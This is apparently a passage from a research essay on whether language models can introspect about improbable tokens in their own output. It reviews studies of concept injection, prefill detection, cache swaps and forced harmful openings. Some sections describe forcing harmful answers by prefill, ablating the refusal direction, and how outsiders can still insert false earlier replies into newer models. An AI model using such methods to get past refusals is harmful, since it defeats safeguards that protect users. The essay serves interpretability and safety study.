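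The layer where injection has the strongest effect is weak evidence that the model uses its stored prediction. In a related experiment, Lindsey injected patterns on the same kind of sentence and let the model say which word came to mind. This worked best about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. In the forced-word experiment, injecting at that layer had no effect, and an earlier layer worked best. If the model used its stored prediction, the pattern would have to travel from the sentence to the position before the reply, change the prediction there, and then reach a later position. Attention only carries information to later layers, so this longer route has to start earlier. Rereading the sentence takes fewer steps, so injecting two-thirds of the way through might have worked too. Lindsey interprets the difference more broadly, as a sign that models use separate mechanisms to name a concept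 and to check a word against it.

Lindsey took each pattern from the moment when the model is about to talk about a word, so the pattern for "bread" may mean "I am going to say bread" or "bread would fit here". Either would make the model more accepting of the word, but only the first acts like a stored prediction. Lindsey concedes that the patterns may have meanings other than the intended one.

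### Does the injection change the judgement or the evidence?

The injection might change only the model's report, as kindgracekind worried. The pattern stays in the cached states while the model answers, so it might influence the answer even if the model would never normally use those states.

Suppose a model disowns any word whose surprise is above 10 bits. An injection could lower the surprise of "bread" from 16.6 bits to 4.3, as in the example above, or it could leave the surprise unchanged and raise the threshold to 20 bits. The model would accept "bread" either way, but only the drop in surprise would show that it had compared the word with a stored prediction.

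Lindsey's controls deal with part of this. If any disturbance raised the threshold, an unrelated word's pattern should have raised it too, but it did not. If "bread" only had to be present somewhere in the states, injecting it after the forced word should have worked, but that failed too. The controls cannot exclude a threshold that moves only when the pattern matches the word and comes before it. That effect is rather specific, though, and looks more like a comparison than a general loosening.

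A harder objection is that the experiment doesn't show that the model needs its earlier states when nothing is injected. It shows only that the model can use them, since changing them can change the answer. In an ordinary conversation, a model might disown "bread" because the word is an odd response to a line about a clock, and its earlier states might mislead it only when an experimenter injects "bread" into them. Evidence from open models suggests that the content of the words matters a good deal. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models Lindsey's question after forcing the opening of harmful answers. When a model disowned the answer, it mostly gave safety or refusal as the reason.

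### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might also make a model more likely to agree with anything. The reply "Yes, I meant to say that" is an agreement, so this effect would lower the apology rate even if the model made no comparison.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found this problem in Llama-3.1-8B using a simpler kind of question. They injected a pattern on one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. After correcting for the model's usual preference for "no", detection appeared to be 97.3% accurate at the strongest setting in the first layer. But when they injected the same patterns and asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" moved by 3.22, compared with 3.19 on the detection question. Across all 40 combinations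 of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The model had not detected anything in particular, and the average shift was smaller than its initial preference for "no" (3.96).

This result matters less for the forced-word experiment, because that experiment compared the matching pattern with an unrelated one, and a push towards "yes" that any pattern causes would appear in both conditions. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no" and found no increase in "yes" after injection, at least at the injection strength that worked best for detecting injected thoughts.

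Hahami and colleagues also found something that a general push towards "yes" can't explain. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a pattern on one of them, and asked which one it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. When they injected patterns on two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance.

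Both abilities depended on injecting the pattern in the first few of the model's 32 layers. From layer 15 on, the model did no better than chance at comparing strengths. Injecting the pattern in the first few layers is close to changing the input, because the state there still mostly represents the word. A stored prediction forms much later, so detecting these early disturbances is weak evidence that a model can read a stored prediction.

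### Clues that are already in the text

Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model can pass many tests of introspection using only its input. Like Llama in the earlier results, Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, often reported an injected thought when they had only tampered with the text by telling it that it was obsessed with some concept. Even with a separate option for tampered text, it couldn't distinguish tampered text from an injected thought and mostly answered that nothing had happened.

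They also re-examined an experiment in which the model had to predict a label based on its own internal states. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, chose a direction in a model's state and measured how far each sentence moved the state along it. They turned each measurement into a label, 0 or 1, and showed the model sentences with their labels. With enough examples, Llama-3.1-8B could often predict the label of a new sentence. Ji-An and colleagues took this as a sign that the model could monitor its own states, although it did much worse than an ideal observer.

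The sentences described moral and immoral behaviour, and the direction that separated the two was the easiest to predict. A model could therefore get the labels right by judging the behaviour described. When *Can LLMs Introspect?* replaced that direction with one based on randomly shuffled labels, Llama's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always giving the more common label. On directions with no obvious meaning, a simple classifier given only the words' starting representations also matched the model.

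In another experiment, the prompt contradicted a fact, and models had to predict how strongly their own states favoured the original fact. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the names in the question was right 57% of the time. Always picking the most common of the three labels would have been right 42% of the time.

None of these tests involved a forced word. Surface clues can't explain why the apology rate changed in Lindsey's runs, because the text was the same every time. They could explain why the model disowned the word in the runs without injection, since "bread" looks out of place to any reader of a line about a clock.

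A similar check on Drori's probe would be useful. If a classifier given only the current token, or the current and previous tokens, predicted the old logit nearly as well, the later layers would have added little.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel raise a stricter objection that would apply even if a model did use its stored prediction. A model uses its internal states to decide whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They would reserve the word for a separate process that takes the model's own computation as its subject and has its own circuits and kinds of error. By that standard, comparing a word with a stored prediction could be an ordinary step in predicting text. The comparison would still let a model recover its surprise, and calling it introspection or not wouldn't change the model's accuracy.

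They also note that outsiders can't repeat Lindsey's experiment on the same models, because they have no access to Claude's internal states.

### What a later question can read from the cache

The experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, described earlier, is the clearest evidence that a model can answer a question using information that is in its cache but not in the text. Their controls show how much of the result a general push towards "yes" could explain.

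When the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% to 39.9%, the odds of "yes" rose about 82-fold. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked 16 questions whose answer is plainly "no", and the probability of "yes" rose by less than 0.2 percentage points. This control is weaker than it looks, because multiplying the odds by 82 would raise a 1 in 100,000 chance of "yes" to only 0.08%, a change that would hardly be visible.

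Questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a much better control. They started near 50%, and the same push would have taken them to almost 99%, but they moved by at most 8 points. The injection therefore did not push every answer towards "yes" equally.

Answers to factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. Under several of the 24 prompts, they shifted more than the answer to the question about the injection did. Some of the effect may therefore come from the injection shifting answers the model was already unsure of.

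Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used mutual information to measure how many bits the model's guess reveals about the true concept. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly would give 3.17 bits. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, which is like narrowing nine concepts down to about three. At layer 62 of 64, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". A general push towards "yes" could not produce these differences between concepts.

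The model detected little about how the experimenters had interfered, since it did about as well when the prompt falsely said they had retrained its weights. When asked vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient, it was 68% to 84% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The information in the cache may therefore reach the model's answer as a general signal that a topic stands out.

These results make it more plausible that the model can use a stored prediction to answer a later question. But they come from a strong pattern that covered the whole opening exchange. An ordinary next-word prediction occupies a single position, and nobody tried to read one back in these tests.

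### Noticing that something is off without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald tested whether detecting an injected concept and naming it depend on the same process in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In their main experiment, they kept injecting the concept while the model wrote its reply. When they stopped injecting it at the end of the question, Qwen named the concept far less often but detected the injection about as often. Correct names also tended to appear later in the reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models first detect a disturbance and then guess what it was, and that continued injection steers the guess towards the right word.

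Putting the concept word in the model's earlier turn had a similar effect. It raised Qwen's rate of naming the concept by up to 17.7 percentage points and its rate of noticing an injection by up to 11.4. In Llama, the largest gains were 9.3 and 7.8 points.

Injection also made Qwen agree to strange claims. At one of the better settings, Qwen said in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% of its replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed to either claim, so Lederman and Mahowald still count the effect as real at these layers, but part of the rate they measured must come from this kind of agreement.

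Surprise is a single number, so it would provide roughly a signal that something is wrong, with no information about what. A model that had only this number for the word "wrong" could detect that the word was unexpected, but it couldn't identify "right" as the expected word. If models detect injections with a signal like that, they may detect improbable words in the same way.

A single number can't explain Lindsey's forced-word result, because the effect depended on which concept the pattern stood for. A model that registered only the amount of disturbance would have responded the same way to "bread" and to an unrelated word. The two findings are compatible if models have more than one process for this, which is also suggested by the differences in which layers worked best across Lindsey's experiments.

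Lederman and Mahowald also found that in many runs where the models answered that they had detected nothing, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was still 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. The last layers suppressed this signal. Asking a model whether it meant to say a word may therefore miss a comparison that took place inside the network, which makes a "no" hard to interpret. The same problem would affect any attempt to measure surprise through a model's own reports.

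### Tests that leave the model's internals alone

Besides adding spaces in front of a finished passage, kindgracekind suggests having the model write the passage with such a prefix and then removing it. In both versions, as described earlier, the network recomputes its predictions for the shifted text, so the result would probably be much the same on either explanation. A more informative prefix would have a large effect on both. Suppose a hidden instruction tells the model to mention bread, the model does so, and the experimenter deletes the instruction before asking about the word. A model that used the recomputed prediction would disown "bread" because the prediction no longer favors it, and a model that reread the text would disown it because the remaining text gives no reason for it.

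This difficulty applies to any test that changes only the text. The tokens determine the stored predictions, so changing the text changes both those predictions and the information the model could use to work out the answer.

kindgracekind also proposes using two models. Each would try to spot inserted words in its own text and in the other's. If models did better on their own text, they might be using their own predictions, but kindgracekind points out that they might simply be familiar with their own style.

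Suppose, for example, that one model's probabilities for A, B, C and D are the usual 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and a second model's are 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.40. The average surprise is 1.65 bits when the first model reads its own text and 2.25 bits when the second model reads the same text. Because ordinary words are more surprising on average under the second model's probabilities, an inserted word stands out less. The second model would have this disadvantage whether it used a stored prediction or worked out the probabilities again later.

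The two-model test could therefore show that a model looking for inserted words uses its own probabilities, or at least its knowledge of its own style, and not only clues that any good reader would notice. It could not show whether the model had stored those probabilities or worked them out again from the text.

| Test | If the model uses its stored prediction | If the model works the answer out from the text |
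|---|---|---|
| Add spaces before the finished passage | Little change | Little change |
| Delete an instruction that explained the word | The model disowns the word | The model disowns the word |
| Compare its own text with another model's | Better on its own text | Better on its own text if it uses its own probabilities or style, otherwise no difference |
| Replace the cached states just before the forced word | The answer changes | The answer stays about the same |

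The last test in the table requires changing the model's internals, but it could use states from an ordinary pass of the network instead of an artificial pattern. An experimenter could run the model on Lindsey's sentence "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", save the keys and values from the position just before the reply, and copy them into the conversation about the clock. The clock sentence would be unchanged, so a model that reread it would still find "bread" out of place, while a model that used the stored prediction would be more likely to accept the word.

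The copied states might also contain a summary of the sentence about baking, which the model could use instead of the prediction. The experimenter could test for that by copying states from a run in which the model reads the same sentence but has to reply with something unrelated, such as a number. Those states would still contain the summary but not a prediction of "bread". If the model accepted "bread" after the original copy but disowned it after this one, the prediction would be the more likely cause.

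## How well models report which tokens they would not have chosen

Most people who notice an odd word in a reply will ask the model about it rather than copy cached states from one conversation to another. The answer is useful only if the model can report something about its own probabilities.

### Asking which of two words is more likely

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. In one experiment they gave each model the start of a text, *C*, and two possible next words. They measured the model's preference directly, from its probabilities:

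$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(w_1 \mid C) - \log P(w_2 \mid C)$$

They also asked the model which word was the better continuation, with "1" and "2" as the allowed answers, and compared the probabilities it gave to each. They averaged over both orders of the words so that a bias toward answering "1" would cancel out.

A match between the two measures doesn't show introspection, because any competent reader can see that some words fit better than others. Song and colleagues therefore compared each model's answers with every other model's probabilities as well as its own. Of the two four-token models in the previous section, one gives A a probability of 0.50 and D 0.05, a preference of 3.3 bits for A. The other gives A 0.20 and D 0.40, a preference of 1 bit for D. If the second model answers that A is the better continuation, its answer matches the first model's probabilities rather than its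 own.

Even if a model couldn't introspect, its reports would match its own probabilities better than another model's, because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. So the researchers looked for an advantage larger than similarity would predict. Their closest comparison was between versions of OLMo trained from different random starting weights.

The researchers found no sign that models report their own probabilities better than those of a similar model. In a companion experiment on grammar, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and its answers tracked a near-twin's probabilities about as well. After they controlled for similarity between models, models matched their own probabilities slightly less well than expected. The word experiment gave the same pattern on Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random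 strings of words, with 1,000 items of each. The last two have no correct answer for all the models to agree on, which should have made it easier to see a model following its own preferences.

The models understood the questions. On ordinary text they nearly always chose the right word, and in the grammar experiment the models with at least 70 billion parameters did better when asked than when the researchers compared probabilities. Their answers seem to come from general knowledge of the language, which overlaps with their probabilities but is not a report of them.

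This test differs from asking a model about an odd word, because the models only chose between two words that someone else supplied. They never had to give a probability or judge their own output. Song and colleagues also accept that larger, closed models might do better. But the earlier calculation about inserted words required a model to distinguish a probability of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million, which is a lot to expect when a model's reports match its own preferences no better than they match a closely related model's.

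The information does seem to be present inside the network. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used a simple regression on a model's internal states to predict the average log-probability of the text so far, with moderately good results. Models are weaker at reporting that information in their answers.

### Training a model to report on itself

Training can improve some self-reports. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict facts about their own replies, such as the second character. Each model predicted its own replies better than other models trained on the same facts could. Song and colleagues suspect that differences between the models explain part of this advantage.

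Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use particular words, from a set of 50, as the first or second word of its replies. They then asked it questions it had not seen in training, such as what its first word would likely be, and found that it had learned to name the right words. For the first word, the model may appear to answer the question only because it has learned to open its replies with that word and does so here too.

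*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a study in which researchers trained models on 5,000 choices that followed a hidden set of weights on five attributes. When asked how heavily they weighted each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. Those answers describe a stable habit, which gives little help with a question about a single event, such as the choice of one word in one reply.

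Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing reports of single events in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained models to report internal values, such as how strongly a neuron had responded to a given token. After ordinary training, the reports correlated well with the true values. But when the researchers overwrote a value while the model was running, the report mostly didn't change to match. The models had learned to guess the value from other clues, which the researchers call causal bypass.

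Overwriting some of the values during training fixed most of the problem. This is encouraging, although nobody in the study trained a model to report surprise. A model trained with ordinary methods to say that C had a surprise of 2.74 bits could learn to estimate the figure from how rare the word is, which would work on most text without using its stored prediction. The reports were also no better than chance for values from late layers at earlier positions, which include nearly settled predictions.

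*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the wider literature, concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions, and cites the temperature reports as a negative result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another review, calls the evidence mixed.

### Prefills of a few tokens

A search turned up no test in which a model had to point out the improbable or replaced tokens in its own output. Cetoli replaced "the" throughout models' replies and counted how often the models mentioned the change, but did not ask them to find it.

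The closest test is the one by Asvin G. and Lindsey mentioned earlier, which used prefills of 4 to 15 tokens. They gave Llama 3.1 70B an open request, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and started its answer with words such as "Haggis is". They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the opening, and asked it to judge at the end whether they had. In five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99.

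The researchers then overwrote the cached keys and values for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The text stayed the same, but the probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight areas tested, the reverse swap could make Llama report that answers it had written freely were prefilled. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so Llama compared the answer with the request only when it was about to report whether the answer was prefilled.

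A model's explanation of why it reported a prefill can be misleading. In one published transcript about colours, Llama correctly reported a prefill and explained that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic" than its usual tone. But in the haggis tests, changing the stored topic changed the model's verdict while the text stayed the same, so tone can't have been the whole reason.

This method would probably fail for a topic chosen by chance. Suppose Llama's stored topic is pizza and the sampler draws "Haggis" as an unlikely first word. The answer's topic would not match the stored one, much as if a person had typed the word, and Llama might wrongly report that the word was prefilled.

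### Everyday preferences

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger study with longer insertions. They wanted questions on which a model has a stable opinion but no reason to refuse, so they used about 1,500 everyday choices, such as whether it prefers indie or blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that each model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, 652 questions remained.

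They then inserted text arguing for one of the two options in the model's reasoning, the first 25 words or so of its answer, or a complete earlier reply. In the basic version, the tested model had written this text itself on request, so the style gave few clues that it had been inserted. They then asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

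Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on their position, and for none of its untouched replies. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of untouched replies that the model correctly identifies as its own. A 35% hit rate with no false alarms gives a balanced accuracy of about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the eight models tested, only three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash scored above chance, and the other four almost never flagged anything.

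The wording of the question made a large difference to how well Opus 4.5 did. It did worse when asked more vaguely whether it had written every word itself, and it flagged 95% of the altered reasoning with the most effective prompting. Warning it about prefills in advance also helped, but its false alarm rate rose from 1% to 12% in one of the conditions with earlier replies.

### Style, formatting and success

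The 95% figure depends heavily on formatting. Outsiders can't add text to the hidden reasoning of closed models, so Wang and colleagues put the inserted reasoning in the visible reply, after a marker that opens a block of reasoning. Opus 4.5 rarely writes that marker when answering a casual question. The researchers had another Claude model sort the reasons Opus gave for its verdicts. When Opus flagged inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure, mostly this marker, in 97% of its explanations and the writing style in 25%.

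The reasons differed for the other insertions. When the researchers had written the opening of the answer, Opus mentioned style in 77% of its explanations and claims it would not normally make, such as liking chewy sweets, in 57%. For earlier replies, it mentioned style in 69% and a contradiction with what it said next in half. Any attentive reader who knew Claude's habits could use these clues. The explanations may not give the real causes, as Llama's remark about poetic tone shows, but they contain little sign that Opus was consulting its own probabilities.

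To test the effect of style alone, the researchers had other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its arguments. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by about 5 for Opus 4.5, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, which relied more on whether the text opposed its preference.

In longer records of software work, Gemini models and GPT-5.2 also seemed to judge authorship by results, as they were more likely to claim successful work as their own. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly all the work, including most of its own successes. In one set of records, the testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing the messages.

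A cleaner test used ordinary conversations in which the researchers replaced one of the assistant's turns, so that every model saw the same material. Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones that ever remarked on the replaced turn.

### Flagging a prefill and drifting back from it

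A model can also abandon an inserted opinion without saying that anything is wrong. In one example, the inserted opening praises colour-coded folders, and Opus 4.5 finishes the sentence with "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels". Wang and colleagues call this resistance and scored it separately from detection. The correlation between the two was only 0.08 across models, conditions and directions.

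| Where the inserted text was | Opus 4.5 flagged it but went along with it | Opus 4.5 drifted back without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| The opening of its answer | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 drifted back in 49% of cases and flagged the text in 35%, so it must have done both in about 24% and neither in about 40%.

A model can drift back without recognising anything. After the inserted praise for colour-coded folders, the network computes a new distribution for every token, and its preference for text labels still shapes those distributions, so the sampler is likely to draw a word like "actually" sooner or later. The results fit this explanation. Text that opposed the model's preference multiplied the odds of drifting back by 6.5 to 32, depending on the model, while rephrasing the text in another model's style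 had almost no effect.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar separation in Llama 3.1 70B. The model was more confident when continuing its own text than when continuing other models' text, and its internal measure of surprise probably contributed to this. But it did not use that measure when judging prefills. So an unexpected word may affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it, and the model's answers would then understate what the network has detected.

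### Harmful answers that models claim as their own

Nguyen and colleagues forced the openings of harmful answers in ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, then asked the models Lindsey's question. Among requests where the forced opening changed whether the model refused, the models said they had meant 25.3% of the forced answers.

That figure is hard to interpret alone, because a model that disowned everything would score a perfect 0%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtract it from the rate at which the model claims its ordinary replies:

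$$\Delta = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{ordinary reply}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{prefilled reply})$$

The recognition gap is the percentage of ordinary answers a model claims as its own minus the percentage of forced answers it claims. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, 74.1 percentage points. It claimed about 87% of its ordinary answers and 12.7% of its forced ones. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps. Qwen3-4B claimed only 5.5% of the harmful answers it had been forced to give, but it claimed about as few of its ordinary ones, so its low rate doesn't show that it could tell them apart.

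When the researchers instead asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the three larger Qwen models almost always said no, for forced and ordinary answers alike, so their gaps fell to zero. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B still had gaps of about 25 points. The two questions don't mean the same thing. If a model had sampled a word by an unlucky draw, its best available answer would be that it didn't mean to say the word and that nobody tampered with its response. Qwen3-14B said this about forced answers, where it was wrong.

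Earlier work had found a direction in models' internal states that is closely tied to refusing harmful requests. To find the source of the recognition gap, Nguyen and colleagues edited the weights of six models so that the models could no longer write along this direction. The gap shrank to within 6 points of zero in all six. Disowning a harmful answer therefore seems to depend heavily on the same mechanism as refusing to give it.

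Removing the refusal direction left general ability nearly intact, with scores on a broad knowledge test within 2.1% of the original. Removing a random direction also closed part of the gap in the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and in Qwen3-14B it did about as much as removing the refusal direction. The two edits differed most clearly in Gemma-3-27B, where the gap stayed at about 18 points after the random edit and fell to 2.4 after the refusal edit. In Qwen3-32B the gap closed mainly because the model began answering that its ordinary replies were not its own.

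Another check used harmless prefills unrelated to the request. The Qwen models' gaps were within 1 point of zero, so these models had been reacting to the harm and not to someone else having written the words. Both Gemma models had gaps at least as large as before, so they were reacting to something else, perhaps that the text was off topic.

Training widened the gap in every model with 8 to 32 billion parameters when the question stayed the same. The improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering, and training made most of the models more likely to go along with a harmful opening.

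### Why a prefill is easier to spot than an unlucky token

A prefill supplies evidence at every token. Suppose someone inserts 25 words, or about 33 tokens, that came from the second four-token model above, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.40, into text by the first, with 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. A reader who knew both sets of probabilities would gain, on average,

$$\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i} = 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

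per token in favour of the second model, where *q* stands for its probabilities and *p* for the first model's. Over 33 tokens that comes to about 29 bits, or odds of roughly 500 million to 1. Real text is less tidy, and a model may use only a fraction of this evidence, but there is plenty to spare.

A single token gives far less evidence. D is the most suspicious of the four, and it favours the second model by only 8 to 1. If someone replaces a token at a known place in one reply in 100, a D there is still about 92% likely to have come from the first model's own sampler. The surrounding text doesn't add much evidence, because the model wrote it in both cases.

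A chance token also tends to be plausible. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of Llama 3.1 70B's predictions in its own chat replies and found a median of 0.02 nats, against 1.74 nats for web text. At most positions in a reply, one token has nearly all the probability. Where several tokens are likely, they are often words that would all fit, so a reader sees no mistake when a less likely one is sampled.

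In the preference study, Opus 4.5 had no false alarms and claimed the untouched replies as its own. Wang and colleagues generated replies at temperature 1, so the untouched ones probably included some unlikely tokens. Opus may not have noticed these tokens, or it may have noticed them and correctly concluded that nobody had inserted them. The answer "me" is correct in both cases, so it doesn't show which one occurred.

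A chance token matters most when it sends the reply in another direction. Suppose Opus picks indie games 95% of the time. In one reply out of twenty, the sampler draws "Blockbuster" as the first word, and the model goes on to defend that choice in its usual voice. That reply looks much like the opposing text in the study, which the tested model had also written. If Opus answered "not me" here, the study's scoring would count it as a false alarm, because the words did come from its own distribution. Requiring seven identical answers doesn't rule out such questions, because one with a 5% chance of the other answer each time would still pass about 70% of the time.

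Detection rates for prefills therefore mostly measure whether a model notices text that is out of character. They give some evidence about whether it can tell that a passage was improbable, but very little about whether it could find a single improbable word. They give no evidence about whether it can tell that a word came from a random draw, because the inserted passages did not come from the sampler.

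### Testing newer Claude models

Anthropic used to promote prefilling as a feature. In an example from its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour and begins Claude's answer with a preference for green. Wang and colleagues' inserted openings are much the same.

Newer models no longer accept prefills. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a note from a company that makes software for building AI agents, Claude 4.6 was the first generation not to accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects them, and Anthropic says Fable 5.1 did too.

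Changing an earlier reply has also become harder. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that each block of reasoning from these models is tied to everything before it in the conversation. If a developer edits an earlier message and then sends back the later reasoning, the request can fail. The developer can still remove that reasoning, or have the software drop it, and continue with the edited text.

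Outsiders can therefore still give Claude Fable 5.2 a false earlier reply, but they can no longer write the opening of its current one. The high detection rates for Opus 4.5 came from inserted reasoning, and outsiders can't repeat that test on Fable 5.2. Because of this restriction, a well-informed model should now conclude that an odd word near the start of its current reply almost certainly came from the sampler, however improbable the word was.
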